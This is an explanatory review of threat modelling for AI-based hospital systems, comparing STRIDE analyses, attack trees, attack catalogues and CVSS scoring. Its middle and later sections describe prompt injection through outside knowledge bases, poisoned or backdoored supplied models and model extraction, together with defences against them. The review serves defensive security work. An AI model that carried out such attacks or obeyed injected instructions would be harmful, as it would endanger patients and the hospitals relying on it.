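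Jaal mentions that someone could steal the patient's phone or infect it with malware, but sets both aside as unlikely and not quite the focus of the thesis. They may be unlikely for any one patient, but if 1% of patients have a phone stolen each year, a service with 5,000 patients will have to deal with about one stolen phone a week.

MITRE and MDIC, by contrast, leave the patient's phone, the doctor's computer and the app store outside the trusted zone. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* includes infected user devices and malicious authorised users among the ways an attack can begin. The attack on the glucose monitor also relied on a phone the attacker had already broken into. HHS gives some support to Jaal's view, since it rates the impact of a stolen device as medium and of malware on a patient's device as low. But those ratings cover leaked data, not false readings that reach a model.

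The assumption affects which remedies a team will consider. Jaal doesn't trust the connection between the app and the central system, so a hospital that followed the thesis would probably encrypt it. If malware on the phone changes a reading from 250 mg/dL to 110 before the app sends it, the hospital will receive the false reading despite the encryption. A digital signature added by the sensor would expose the change, but a team that has drawn the phone as trusted is unlikely to ask for one.

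Jaal and Bahsi were studying the machine-learning parts and had to simplify something, but a false reading from the phone can still do harm well inside the part of the system they examined.

### A purchased language model

Nagaraja and Bahsi's diagram shows how the system's layout changes when a hospital installs somebody else's model. They based it on openCHA, an open-source health assistant. A user types a question into a web application, which passes it to an orchestrator, the software that coordinates the work. Its task executor collects what the answer requires, such as a translation, the patient's records or an entry from a medical knowledge base. Its task planner works out the steps and queries the language model.

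| | Jaal and Bahsi | Nagaraja and Bahsi |
|---|---|---|
| External entities | 2: patient, doctor | 5: user, translator, knowledge base, outside analysis models, third-party repository |
| Processes | 10: three sensors, controller, app, central healthcare system, data engineering, training, tuning, performance monitoring | 7: web application, healthcare platform, task executor, task planner, language model, model deployment, performance monitoring |
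| Data stores | 2: central database, model registry | 4: patient database, orchestrator's working data, model store, logs |
| Data flows | 25 | 33 |
| Trust boundaries | 6: sensors, patient, doctor, data processing, model development, model operation | 8: user, healthcare platform, external resources, orchestrator, language model, third-party repository, model management, logs |

The diagram no longer includes data engineering, training and tuning, because the supplier does that work. The third-party repository replaces them, and the hospital downloads new versions of the model from it. Because the repository is an external entity, Nagaraja and Bahsi consider only whether an update really comes from the supplier and whether there is a record of its arrival. They leave the other four threat types to the supplier's contract, though they do consider whether someone could intercept the connection.

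If an attacker poisons the model before the supplier releases it, the update will still come from the right company, arrive unaltered and appear in the log, so these checks won't catch it. Mauri and Damiani warn that attackers can manipulate pre-trained models along the supply chain. A contract may help the hospital recover its losses, but it doesn't stop the model from giving bad advice. The hospital could add a process that tests every new version before it enters the model store. This wouldn't reliably find a well-hidden backdoor, but it might catch cruder damage.

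The orchestrator has its own trusted zone. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) keep the eight boundaries and the assumption that flows inside each one are secure. Yet the task executor brings in text from the translator and the knowledge base, and the orchestrator stores it where the task planner can read it. If a malicious instruction gets past the first check, the planner does not need to check it again under that assumption. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, their other paper that month, does count unvalidated shared context as a possible attack step.

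### A model run by another company

If the hospital sends its queries to a model on another company's computers, Nagaraja and Bahsi would draw that model as an external entity. Cagnazzo and colleagues used the same symbol, and it is correct here because the hospital cannot inspect or protect the model. The main threats are spoofing and repudiation. An attacker might corrupt the internet's address system so that the hospital's queries go to a fake service, or steal the key that identifies the hospital to the real one. Poor logs would make either attack hard to trace.

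The team still checks the flows to and from the service for the usual threats of tampering, disclosure and denial of service. The symbol doesn't cover disclosure by the provider, which receives patient data with every query. The team has to add that threat by hand and find out what data the provider keeps and who can read it.

Some arrangements fall between these cases. Nagaraja and Bahsi's 2025 diagram assumes that the hospital uses the purchased model unchanged, but both of their 2026 papers allow for fine-tuning (further training on new data). A hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own records should put the training process back on the diagram, along with the training data store and the people who can change its contents.

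## Listing the threats to each part of the system

Once the team has drawn the system, it asks what an attacker could do to each part. Each kind of symbol on the diagram has its own set of STRIDE threat types. This makes fifteen combinations, and the table gives an example of each.

| Threat type | External entity | Data flow | Data store | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger logs in as a doctor | – | – | A fake program poses as the central healthcare system |
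| Tampering | – | Someone changes a reading in transit | Someone replaces the stored model | Someone alters the training program |
| Repudiation | A doctor denies having changed a record | – | Someone erases the log of model changes | Software keeps no proof of who relabelled a scan |
| Information disclosure | – | Someone reads queries on the network | Someone copies the model | Someone reads records while software prepares them |
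| Denial of service | – | Someone blocks the connection | Someone fills the store | Someone crashes the monitoring software |
| Elevation of privilege | – | – | – | A user who may only view records starts editing them |

Repudiation matters for a data store mainly when it holds logs or other audit records, as Jaal notes.

### Element by element or flow by flow

Asking every applicable question about every element would produce 147 questions for Jaal and Bahsi's diagram and 167 for Nagaraja and Bahsi's. Jaal and Bahsi had far fewer because they concentrated on the machine-learning parts and trusted the flows inside each boundary. They were left with 46 questions about four processes, the model registry and six flows, and another six about the central healthcare system.

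This approach is called STRIDE-per-element. The alternative, STRIDE-per-interaction, examines only the data flows that cross a trust boundary, which makes it more practical for a large system. Jaal and Bahsi chose STRIDE-per-element because their system was small enough and they wanted to consider what each part does in the machine-learning life cycle. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose it too, because it ties each threat to a component and is easier for people with little technical knowledge to follow.

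The two approaches differ less than their names suggest, since Jaal and Bahsi also skip any element that exchanges no data across a boundary. But going by element makes it easier to notice threats inside a process. For example, if someone adds a malicious library to the data engineering software, the arrows on the diagram don't change. A drawback is that going by element separates the query from the prediction, and an attacker who wants to copy the model by eavesdropping needs both.

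A team can use both approaches. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* starts from the element-by-element analysis of the language-model system, then assigns the threats to the system's eight boundaries and treats every flow across a boundary as a possible way in for an attacker.

### Three elements in full

For each type of threat, the team can ask a conventional question, which would apply to any hospital software, and an AI-specific one.

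An attacker could tamper with the query on its way to the model registry, perhaps swapping two patients' identifiers so that each gets the other's prediction. This is a conventional threat, but the attacker could also use the same access for evasion, which is specific to AI. Checking that the message arrived unaltered would stop both.

Information disclosure includes the conventional threat that someone could read the query and steal the patient's data. They could also learn about the model, which is an AI-specific threat. An eavesdropper who collects both the queries and the predictions can copy the model without sending any queries, so encryption would help but a limit on queries would not.

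For denial of service, the team first asks whether someone could flood the registry and leave doctors without predictions. Jaal considers this more serious than blocking the training data, because doctors may need predictions at any time, while the hospital trains models only occasionally. The AI-specific question is whether a few unusual queries could tie up the model, as in the energy-latency attacks that Jaal leaves out. Mauri and Damiani do list such attacks, but in their example someone with access to the platform moves the model from a graphics processor to an ordinary one, which doubles its response time. Such a move would also slow many programs that don't use machine learning.

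An attacker could tamper with the model in the registry by replacing it, which is a conventional threat, or by altering it, which is an AI-specific one. Jaal and Bahsi point out that either attack could change a diagnosis from a critical disease to normal.

The conventional disclosure threat is that someone copies the model file. Jaal and Bahsi mainly treat this as theft of intellectual property. But some reconstruction attacks work from a model's parameters, so the team should also ask what the file could reveal about the patients in the training data. If it could reveal a lot, the hospital should protect the file as carefully as it protects the patients' records.

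For repudiation, the team should ask whether someone could change the model and then erase the log, and whether the hospital could prove which model made a given prediction. Mauri and Damiani include this second concern in their definition of non-repudiation for machine learning, which is that nobody can deny that a model's output came from that model. If a wrong prediction harms a patient in May and the hospital replaces the model twice before anyone investigates, it will find it hard to prove which model was responsible unless it has kept good records.

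Denial of service at the registry could mean that it stops responding. It could also mean that it returns useless output, because Mauri and Damiani count a model as available only if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise. An alarm that checks only whether the server is running would miss this second kind of failure.

Data engineering is a process, so all six types apply.

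| Threat type | Conventional question | AI-specific question |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could another program pose as data engineering and receive patients' raw records? | Could that program send false labelled records to training? |
| Tampering | Could someone make the software run malicious code? | Could someone change labels or features so that the model learns something false? |
| Repudiation | Could someone hide what they did? | Could the hospital trace a wrong label to whoever added it? |
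| Information disclosure | Could someone read the patients' records? | Could someone learn which features the model uses, and so how to fool it? |
| Denial of service | Could someone stop the software? | Could someone delay the retraining that would replace a faulty model? |
| Elevation of privilege | Could a user gain powers beyond their role? | Could someone who may only view records start changing labels? |

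Some of the AI-specific questions go further than Jaal, who treats repudiation, denial of service and elevation of privilege as general threats that can assist an attack on the model. Jaal also rates denial of service as minor here because the hospital runs data engineering only occasionally. That rating is usually right, but denial of service is a more serious threat in the week after the hospital discovers that its model is poisoned.

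Jaal and Bahsi write that an attacker who gets into data engineering could reprogram the model. This seems to be a mistake, because data engineering handles data, not the model. Their list of threats puts data poisoning there instead, which fits better.

### The eighteen threats

Jaal and Bahsi report 18 threats to the machine-learning parts of the system and their connections. Ten concern data flows, three concern the registry and five concern processes. Eight are AI-specific and ten are conventional. Several appear at more than one type of element, so only 11 are distinct.

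Jaal's thesis includes the whole list. Each filled cell in the table below is one of the 18 entries and gives the conventional attack or weakness that Jaal names as a way to carry out that threat.

| Threat | Kind | Data flows | Model registry | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | AI-specific | Interception or spoofing | – | Malware, backdoors, software flaws or privilege escalation |
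| Evasion | AI-specific | Interception | – | – |
| Model extraction | AI-specific | Spoofing a process that may query the model | – | – |
| Membership inference | AI-specific | Spoofing a process that may query the model | – | – |
| Data reconstruction | AI-specific | Spoofing the central healthcare system | – | – |
| Model reprogramming | AI-specific | – | Weak access control | Weak access control |
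| Model replacement | Conventional | Interception | Weak access control | – |
| Model capturing (copying the model) | Conventional | Eavesdropping | Faulty access control | Faulty access control |
| Loss of data confidentiality | Conventional | Eavesdropping | – | Malware, backdoors or software flaws |
| Untrustworthy data | Conventional | Interception | – | None named |
| Denial of service | Conventional | Spoofing the source of requests | – | – |

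Seventeen of the 18 entries include a way for an attacker to get in. The exception is untrustworthy data in the central healthcare system, where Jaal supposes that an attacker has corrupted the medical records but doesn't suggest how.

The repeated entries are worth keeping because their remedies differ. Encryption would stop someone from copying the model as it crosses the network, but it would not stop a thief who has a valid login to the registry.

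The total also depends on how the threats are grouped. One entry for lost confidentiality covers three data flows, and another covers three processes. Counting each element separately would give 24 threats instead of 18, but the hospital's security would be the same.

More importantly, the list omits some threats that Jaal discusses. Jaal warns that tampering with a prediction could have severe consequences, but the list's only entries for the prediction flow are extraction, membership inference and reconstruction. A hospital that copied the list would overlook perhaps the simplest attack, changing "high risk" to "low risk" before the prediction reaches the doctor. The list also omits reading the queries and tampering with the monitoring data. A team can avoid such gaps by checking its final list against its notes on each element.

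### Attack-tree patterns as prompts

STRIDE includes tampering with a data flow as a threat to consider, but not how someone might do it. To find possible methods, Jaal used attack-tree patterns that Michael Howard and colleagues had written for ordinary software. Each pattern covers one type of threat to one type of element and branches into common ways to carry it out.

The pattern for tampering with a data flow worked well when Jaal applied it to the training data. Its branches led to interception, weak checks on messages and replay, which means resending valid messages. Replay is easy to overlook as a form of poisoning because every record is genuine. Suppose 50 of 5,000 training records come from patients who reacted badly to a drug. If an attacker resends each of those 50 records 19 times, such records rise from 1% to about 17% of the data, and the model may greatly overestimate the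 drug's danger. A unique number on each record would let the hospital reject the duplicates, but a digital signature wouldn't help.

The patterns were least useful for data engineering. The pattern for tampering with a process covers false credentials, bad input that corrupts the program, unauthorised access to memory, and malicious code in a library. It has no branch for a program that works correctly on corrupted data, which is the main danger in data engineering. Jaal found a similar gap in the pattern for information disclosure, which lacks branches for leaked or intercepted data.

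Mauri and Damiani drew a tree that could fill part of the gap. Their example is a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. In one branch, an attacker injects false data. In another, the attacker flips the labels on real data. They ruled out the first because the equipment signs its readings, but kept the second because staff add the labels later. The same could happen in a hospital, where the blood-sugar sensor's signature would protect the reading but not the diagnosis that someone adds later.

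Jaal also dismissed some branches too quickly. One was the side channel, a leak through physical signs such as a computer's running time or power use. Jaal considered it irrelevant to the registry, but Mauri and Damiani report that attackers can estimate a model's parameters by observing the hardware that runs it. A hospital with a locked server room may decide to ignore this threat, but it should write down why.

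Jaal concluded that STRIDE could produce a good list without the trees, but the trees could not do so without STRIDE.

### Attack catalogues

The team also needs to know which attacks exist. A security specialist who has never heard of membership inference probably won't think of it when looking at an arrow marked "prediction". Jaal and Bahsi took their AI-specific attacks from NIST's taxonomy and a list by Microsoft, and acknowledge that they did not build a full catalogue of their own.

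The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues helps a team work out what an attack requires. MITRE ATLAS is a larger catalogue of techniques against AI systems, with case studies and remedies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project, many of them for language models and AI agents. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and lets users filter techniques by maturity, which helps a team separate established threats from emerging ones.

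The October version of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

For language models, many teams start with the ten risks listed by OWASP, an open-source security community. Nagaraja and Bahsi matched an earlier edition to ATLAS and found no ATLAS equivalent for three of its entries. OWASP (2026) has since published a new edition, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives its headings. The last column below shows the closest match by name.

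| Entry in the earlier OWASP list | Equivalent in ATLAS | Closest heading in the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Insecure output handling | None | Improper output handling |
| Training data poisoning | Poisoning training data | Data and model poisoning |
| Model denial of service | Denial of ML service | Unbounded consumption |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | ML supply chain compromise | Supply chain risks |
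| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM data leakage | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Insecure plugin design | LLM plugin compromise | None |
| Excessive agency (the model can do more than it should) | None | Excessive agency |
| Overreliance | None | Misinformation |
| Model theft | Extract ML model | None |

Nagaraja and Bahsi added insecure output handling and excessive agency to their own catalogue but left out overreliance because they assumed the model's answers were trustworthy. That is a strong assumption in a hospital, where an attack on the model often harms the patient only if a clinician believes the model's answer.

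The 2026 list has two headings with no counterpart in the earlier one: hidden context exposure, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the strings of numbers that software uses to find relevant documents). Model theft no longer has its own heading, so a team that used only the current list might forget it. The order has also changed, so a threat model should identify risks by name and edition as well as number.

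The gaps in ATLAS may have closed since Nagaraja and Bahsi consulted it in October 2024. OWASP now maps its own list to ATLAS and NIST's work, which should save teams some of the effort.

Matching a threat to a catalogue entry doesn't show that a similar device has been attacked. Choobdar, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Smart Sensing Insole Systems*, modelled threats to insoles that warn people with diabetes about pressure on their feet. They matched the threats to entries in the ATT&CK catalogue, such as "data manipulation" for altered readings, but caution that these matches are analogies, not evidence of attacks on insoles.

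### Starting from assets

Mauri and Damiani's asset-based method, STRIDE-AI, borrows from failure mode and effects analysis. The threat-modelling team records how each asset could fail, what the asset needs from other assets, and which security property each failure would violate. The team then uses that property to identify the corresponding STRIDE threat.

A hospital uses held-out cases to check how well a working model performs. The cases fail at this if the accuracy measured on them doesn't reflect the model's performance on real patients. Such a failure could violate the data's integrity, which corresponds to tampering, and Mauri and Damiani cite attacks that poison held-out data to produce misleading results. Jaal considered tampering with the same kind of data and mainly expected it to cause unnecessary retraining. A team that asks what the data are for is more likely to see that an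 attacker could make a bad model look good.

Mauri and Damiani also redefine the security properties for machine learning. For confidentiality, let f be the training data and F the model trained on it. Remove any one record e, put a random record r in its place, and train a second model:

F′ = the model trained on f − {e} + {r}.

The training data are confidential if someone who observes F can infer no more about e than someone who observes F′. This definition is useful because it covers leaks through the model's answers, which can occur even if a hospital locks up every record. It permits no leakage, so it is stricter than differential privacy, which compares similar pairs of models but allows a measured amount.

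STRIDE-AI can reveal failures that can occur without an attacker, such as training data that underrepresent older patients. But it takes a lot of manual work, and Mauri and Damiani accept that nobody can list every failure at the first attempt.

ThreatFinderAI, a tool described in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024), automates much of the search for threats. The user first chooses the most important asset and what to protect about it, such as the confidentiality of patient data, then draws the system using 72 symbols for AI assets. Each symbol has a machine-readable label, so the tool can extract the assets and look up related threats in ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange, and a catalogue from the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The user then discards any threats that don't apply.

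In one case, a law firm wanted a language model to draft letters. The tool found ten assets, four of which mattered for confidentiality. It suggested six threats to the customer data. The user removed the three that arise during development, which was reasonable because the firm wasn't training a model on its customers' data. A hospital that retrains on patients' records would need to keep those threats.

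The tool's collection holds 96 threats. Four experts who modelled a healthcare data platform by hand found 44 threats, all of which were in the collection. This suggests the catalogues are broad. Some of the other 52 threats may not apply to that platform, so the experts didn't necessarily miss them.

The tool depends heavily on the diagram, since it can't suggest threats to training data that the diagram leaves out. Von der Assen and colleagues therefore tell users to include data collection even when a supplier does it. Nagaraja and Bahsi left data collection off their diagram, and their list of threats doesn't include poisoned training data.

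### One threat at two elements

Nagaraja and Bahsi list prompt injection twice, once for the data flow from the user to the web application and once for the language model. Security staff would filter the flow and data scientists would fine-tune the model, so Nagaraja and Bahsi recommend that the two teams, which often work separately, plan these defences together.

The hospital's filter checks what users type, so it would still miss an instruction that arrives from the outside knowledge base. The hospital would need another filter for outside text. Its data scientists can't fine-tune the model, because the hospital uses it unchanged from the supplier, so the hospital might also have to ask the supplier for a model that is more resistant to such instructions.

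If the team merged the two entries, someone could install the first filter and mark prompt injection as solved. Keeping both entries and giving each a named owner is safer.

### What STRIDE leaves out

STRIDE helps a team find and classify threats but doesn't rank them. Choobdar and colleagues stress that their STRIDE analysis did not assess how likely or easy an attack was, what conditions it depended on, or how badly it could hurt a patient. The table gives one line each to a leaked step count and an altered pressure reading that hides a developing foot ulcer, without showing which is more serious.

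STRIDE's biggest gap is privacy. It covers disclosure to people who should not see the data, but people with permission can also violate a patient's privacy. Suppose a hospital removes names from its queries before sending them to an outside company, but leaves in the serial number of each patient's sensor. The company can then link a year of readings to one patient, and may be able to identify them from their routine, without breaking in or intercepting any messages.

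To privacy specialists, linkability means being able to tell that two pieces of data concern the same person. Identifiability means being able to tell who that person is. Detectability means being able to tell that data about someone exist, even without reading them. If a clinic sends encrypted queries to a model used only for HIV, anyone who can see that a patient's phone triggered a query has learned something sensitive about that patient.

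Jaal and Bahsi say that their threat model is not a complete privacy analysis, and Nagaraja and Bahsi say the same of theirs. Both pairs point to work by Deng and colleagues, who published a privacy checklist called LINDDUN in 2011. A hospital could apply LINDDUN to the same data flow diagram, but it sometimes conflicts with STRIDE. In STRIDE, it is a threat if someone can deny what they did, while in LINDDUN it can be a threat if they can't, because a log that proves which doctor opened a file may also prove that the patient visited an addiction clinic. The hospital probably needs the log anyway, but it can limit who reads the log and how long it is kept.

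## Joining threats into attack paths and scoring them

A team can't rank the threats on a STRIDE list because the list doesn't show who can reach each component or where its output goes. The likelihood of "prompt injection at the language model", for example, depends on who can get text to the model, which might be anyone on the internet or only the staff of one clinic. The harm depends on where the answer goes, since a patient at home might act on a false dose that a pharmacist would probably query. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment*, Nagaraja and Bahsi trace the problem to teams looking for threats one component at a time, which leaves out both what an attacker must do first and what the attack finally achieves.

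They therefore use attack trees to join the threats into attack paths, and then score the paths. Each path is a chain of steps from an attacker's entry point to a goal.

### How steps combine in an attack tree

Suppose a thief wants to read a patient's record through the hospital's AI assistant, using a doctor's account. The thief can guess the doctor's password, buy it or read it off a note. Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an OR node. The thief also needs the doctor's phone, which produces a login code. The thief can get the password and the phone in either order, so they meet at an AND node. Asking the assistant for the record has to come last, so it joins the other steps through an ordered AND, which security researchers call SAND.

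The attack trees in Schneier's 1999 article had only OR nodes and plain AND nodes, which don't set an order for the steps. People were already using trees with ordered AND nodes when *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) gave such trees their first formal foundation.

In the simplest calculation, the team marks each step at the bottom of the tree as possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any of its branches is, and an AND node only if all of them are. The team can then test a defence by marking the step it blocks as impossible and checking whether the goal is still possible.

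The choice between an AND node and an OR node makes a big difference. Nagaraja and Bahsi put an AND node above three conditions for poisoning a language model: the attacker can reach the training data, the hospital plans to retrain the model, and nobody filters the data properly. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, their other paper from March 2026, joins the same three conditions with "or". The AND node is surely right, since planning to retrain a model doesn't by itself give anyone a way to poison it. It also means the hospital can stop the attack by removing any one of the conditions, whereas with an OR node it would have to remove all three.

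### Precondition, execution and impact

Nagaraja and Bahsi divide every path into three parts. The precondition is what must be true before the attack can work, the execution is the attack itself, and the impact is the final result.

In indirect prompt injection, for example, the precondition is that the assistant accepts text from outside sources, such as a translator or a medical knowledge base, without checking it. To execute the attack, the attacker hides an instruction in one of those sources. The impact is that the model recommends a drug the patient must not have. An attacker could also add false medical facts to the knowledge base, with no hidden instruction. This attack has the same precondition, so a single check on incoming text might hinder both.

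The division also helps a team sort its defences. A second login check makes the precondition harder to achieve. Filters on the model's input make execution harder, and letting the assistant see only one patient's record at a time limits the impact.

Nagaraja and Bahsi call an attack path indirect if the harm comes through a side effect. For example, a prompt that makes the model write without stopping might fill the queue of waiting requests and lock doctors out. They call a path situational if it works only in unusual conditions, such as when two particular programs are running together. Direct paths tend to be more feasible and more urgent to fix.

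### Three goals and five ways to alter care

Nagaraja and Bahsi draw one tree for each of three goals: altering a patient's medical care, leaking medical records, and blocking access to the records or the assistant. The tree for altering care has five main branches.

| Branch | What the attacker needs first | What the attacker then does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Control of what reaches the model, for example through a stolen login | Gives the model a harmful instruction |
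| Session mismanagement | A system that doesn't separate users' conversations or clear old ones | Takes over a conversation, or plants a session number that a doctor later uses |
| Orchestration errors | Weak checks in the orchestrator | Adds, skips or reorders tasks, such as an allergy check before treatment |
| Model tampering | Access to the model or its training data | Poisons, replaces or copies the model |
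| Web interception | A position on the network between the user and the web application | Changes words in transit, such as one painkiller's name to another's |

Copying a model doesn't alter anyone's care, so it fits this tree only as preparation for another attack.

In the tree for leaking records, an attacker can steal a user's session, extract training data, carry out membership inference or exploit a cache, which stores recent results so that the system can answer faster. If the system doesn't keep users' results apart, one person can receive part of an answer meant for another. The tree for blocking access has seven branches, including flooding the model with prompts and trapping the orchestrator in an endless loop.

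The same step can appear in more than one tree. Someone who has stolen a doctor's session could use it to change a prescription or to read a patient's history.

### Scoring risks from 1 to 5

In the simpler of their two scoring methods, Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. A likelihood of 1 means rare and 5 means almost certain. An impact of 1 means no clinical harm, 3 means recoverable harm to one patient, and 5 means a threat to life or the failure of the whole system. They judge likelihood by how much technical skill and knowledge of the hospital's procedures an attack requires.

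They found four risks in the tree for altering care:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

An attacker could cause a misdiagnosis in several ways, and Nagaraja and Bahsi base the score on the likelihood of the most feasible one. In this case, that is direct prompt injection, which requires no medical knowledge and only ordinary access. If the hospital blocked it, the score would depend on the next most feasible path, session mismanagement. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the likelihood of that path at 3 for an outsider who steals a session blindly and 4 for an insider who knows how sessions work, so the score would fall to 15 for the outsider but stay at 20 for the insider.

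Multiplying likelihood and impact ratings is quick, and people without security training can do it. But the ratings are ranks, and multiplying them treats them as quantities. A nuisance that happens constantly scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a catastrophe that almost never happens scores 1 × 5 = 5. A hospital should therefore look at both ratings as well as the product.

The method also has no fixed rule for rating a path that combines several attacks. The easiest way to trigger an unauthorised procedure combines prompt injection, rated 4, with manipulation of the orchestrator, rated 2 to 3. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the combination 3. Another team might just as reasonably choose 2, which would cut the score from 12 to 8.

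### Scoring each step with CVSS

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* replaces these judgements with a calculation. It uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used standard for rating the severity of software flaws. CVSS calculates a flaw's exploitability separately from the harm it could do:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the values of the four factors.

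| Factor | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | From where can someone attack? | Any network 0.85; neighbouring network 0.62; the computer itself 0.55; only by physical contact 0.2 |
| AC, attack complexity | Does the attack need special preparation or conditions? | No (low complexity) 0.77; yes (high complexity) 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85; an ordinary user's 0.62; an administrator's 0.27 |
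| UI, user interaction | Must another person do something, such as click a link? | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |

The easiest attack scores 3.89 and the hardest 0.12. These scores are not probabilities, so an attack that scores 3 isn't necessarily twice as likely as one that scores 1.5.

A team at the conceptual design stage has no software to examine, so for each step in the tree it looks for a similar flaw in the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities and reuses the four values from that flaw's rating. If several flaws fit, the team uses the one that is easiest to exploit.

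To combine the steps, the team then takes the highest exploitability at an OR node, because the attacker can choose the easiest option. At an AND node it takes the lowest, because the attacker has to complete every step, including the hardest. It also takes the lowest at an ordered AND, which joins the precondition to the execution.

Before scoring the execution, the team replaces its attack complexity with the value that most of the preconditions have, or with high if there is a tie. They do this because an attacker who got in by a fragile method, such as one that depends on rare timing, probably has a less reliable position to attack from.

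The team adds impact only once, at the goal. A stolen session can lead to altered care or to leaked records, and counting the harm at every step would count it several times over. For harm that stays within the system under attack, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formulas as

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Score = Impact + E, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

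C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for some loss and 0.56 for total loss.

### The prompt-injection branch

Prompt injection shows how the calculation works. The attacker first needs to control what reaches the model, and the tree has five ways to do this. The table gives the exploitability of each before and after the hospital adds a defence.

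| Precondition | What makes it harder than the easiest attack | E before | Defence | E after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infecting a user's device | Nothing | 3.89 | Tie each session to a known device | 1.62 |
| Stealing a user's login | Needs an ordinary user's access | 2.84 | Second login check | 1.23 |
| Being a malicious authorised user | Needs an ordinary user's access | 2.84 | Stricter limits on each role | 1.23 |
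| Intercepting web traffic | High complexity | 2.22 | Stricter encryption and certificate checks | 1.62 |
| Stealing an API key, a code that lets programs connect | Needs an ordinary user's access and someone else's action | 2.07 | Fewer permissions for each key | 0.90 |

For the stolen login, the calculation is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84.

The attacker needs only one of the five preconditions, so together they take the highest score among them, 3.89. Four of the five have low complexity, so the execution is also rated low complexity. The attacker can then inject the prompt directly or indirectly, and both methods score 3.89. The path takes the lower of the two stage scores, so it also scores 3.89.

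The paper counts only a total loss of integrity at the goal of the attack path, which gives an impact score of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding the exploitability score gives 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5, or "High" on the CVSS scale.

Now suppose the hospital adds only the second login check. The exploitability of stealing a login falls from 2.84 to 1.23, but the path stays at 3.89 and the final score at 7.5, because the attacker can still infect a device. Short-lived sessions would further reduce the exploitability of stealing a login, to 0.71, but the path would still stay at 3.89.

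A second login check may still be worth having, because criminals often log in with stolen accounts and some of them may not look for an easier way in. The calculation shows only that the hospital shouldn't rely on that check alone.

### Where to put the defences

The paper compares four sets of defences for this branch. It gives each defence a cost level from 1 (a small change that a single engineer can make) to 4 (a programme across the whole organisation).

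| What the hospital hardens | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Final score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| One precondition (infected devices) | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| All five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| The model's side only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| All five preconditions, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

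The cost column gives the range of cost levels among the individual defences, not their total cost. Hardening all five preconditions takes six separate measures, so the total is probably higher than "2–3" suggests.

The paper includes three guardrails on the model's side. The hospital can clean up unusual characters and wording in prompts, put instructions and data in separate marked fields, and block text that tries to override the developer's rules. Each raises the attack complexity from low to high. Those are the only two values, so adding a second or third guardrail doesn't change the score. Marked fields alone, at cost level 1, would therefore lower the path's score to 2.22. In practice, the other two might catch attacks that get past the marked fields.

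Human approval requires a clinician to confirm any high-impact action before it happens. It is the most burdensome measure because staff have to do it every day. When the hospital has already hardened all five preconditions, approval doesn't lower the path's score any further, though the paper still recommends it as a last safeguard. The paper doesn't score human approval and guardrails without the other measures, but its formulas would give that combination 1.62, the same score as hardening all five preconditions. A hospital that can't control its patients' devices therefore has another way to reach that score.

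The best place for a defence depends on the branch. For orchestration errors, hardening the execution alone lowers the path's score to 1.62, the same as hardening all the preconditions does. The measures include a list of permitted tasks, a fixed order for them, and signed answers from outside tools.

One weakness can affect many attack paths. All seven branches for blocking access share the same five preconditions, and two of these, poor authentication and unlimited requests from other programs, score 3.89 each. Fixing only one of them would change none of the seven branch scores. If the hospital reduced both scores to 2.84 or less, every branch would fall to 6.5 or lower.

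The scores don't reflect the benefits of some useful defences. Alarms, logs and regular key changes don't make an individual attack harder, so the paper treats them separately. It also keeps impact fixed when it compares defences. If the hospital limits the assistant to one patient's record at a time, a successful attack may leak one record instead of 50,000, but the score stays the same, so the hospital has to weigh such measures separately.

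### Paths that tie

The paper uses CVSS to help a team rank its threats, but 13 of the 15 branches score 7.5. This is partly because the paper initially assumes no defences and draws mostly on flaws that anyone can exploit over a network. It also gives all three goals an impact of 3.60, so a fatal change to a prescription counts the same as a leaked record. The paper acknowledges the ties and recommends looking at how scores change when a hospital adds defences.

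The two methods also disagree about the branches for altering care:

| Branch | Likelihood (1–5) | Exploitability of the path | Final CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Session mismanagement | 3–4 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Web interception | 3 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Orchestration errors | 2–3 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Model tampering | 2–3 | 3.89 | 7.5 |

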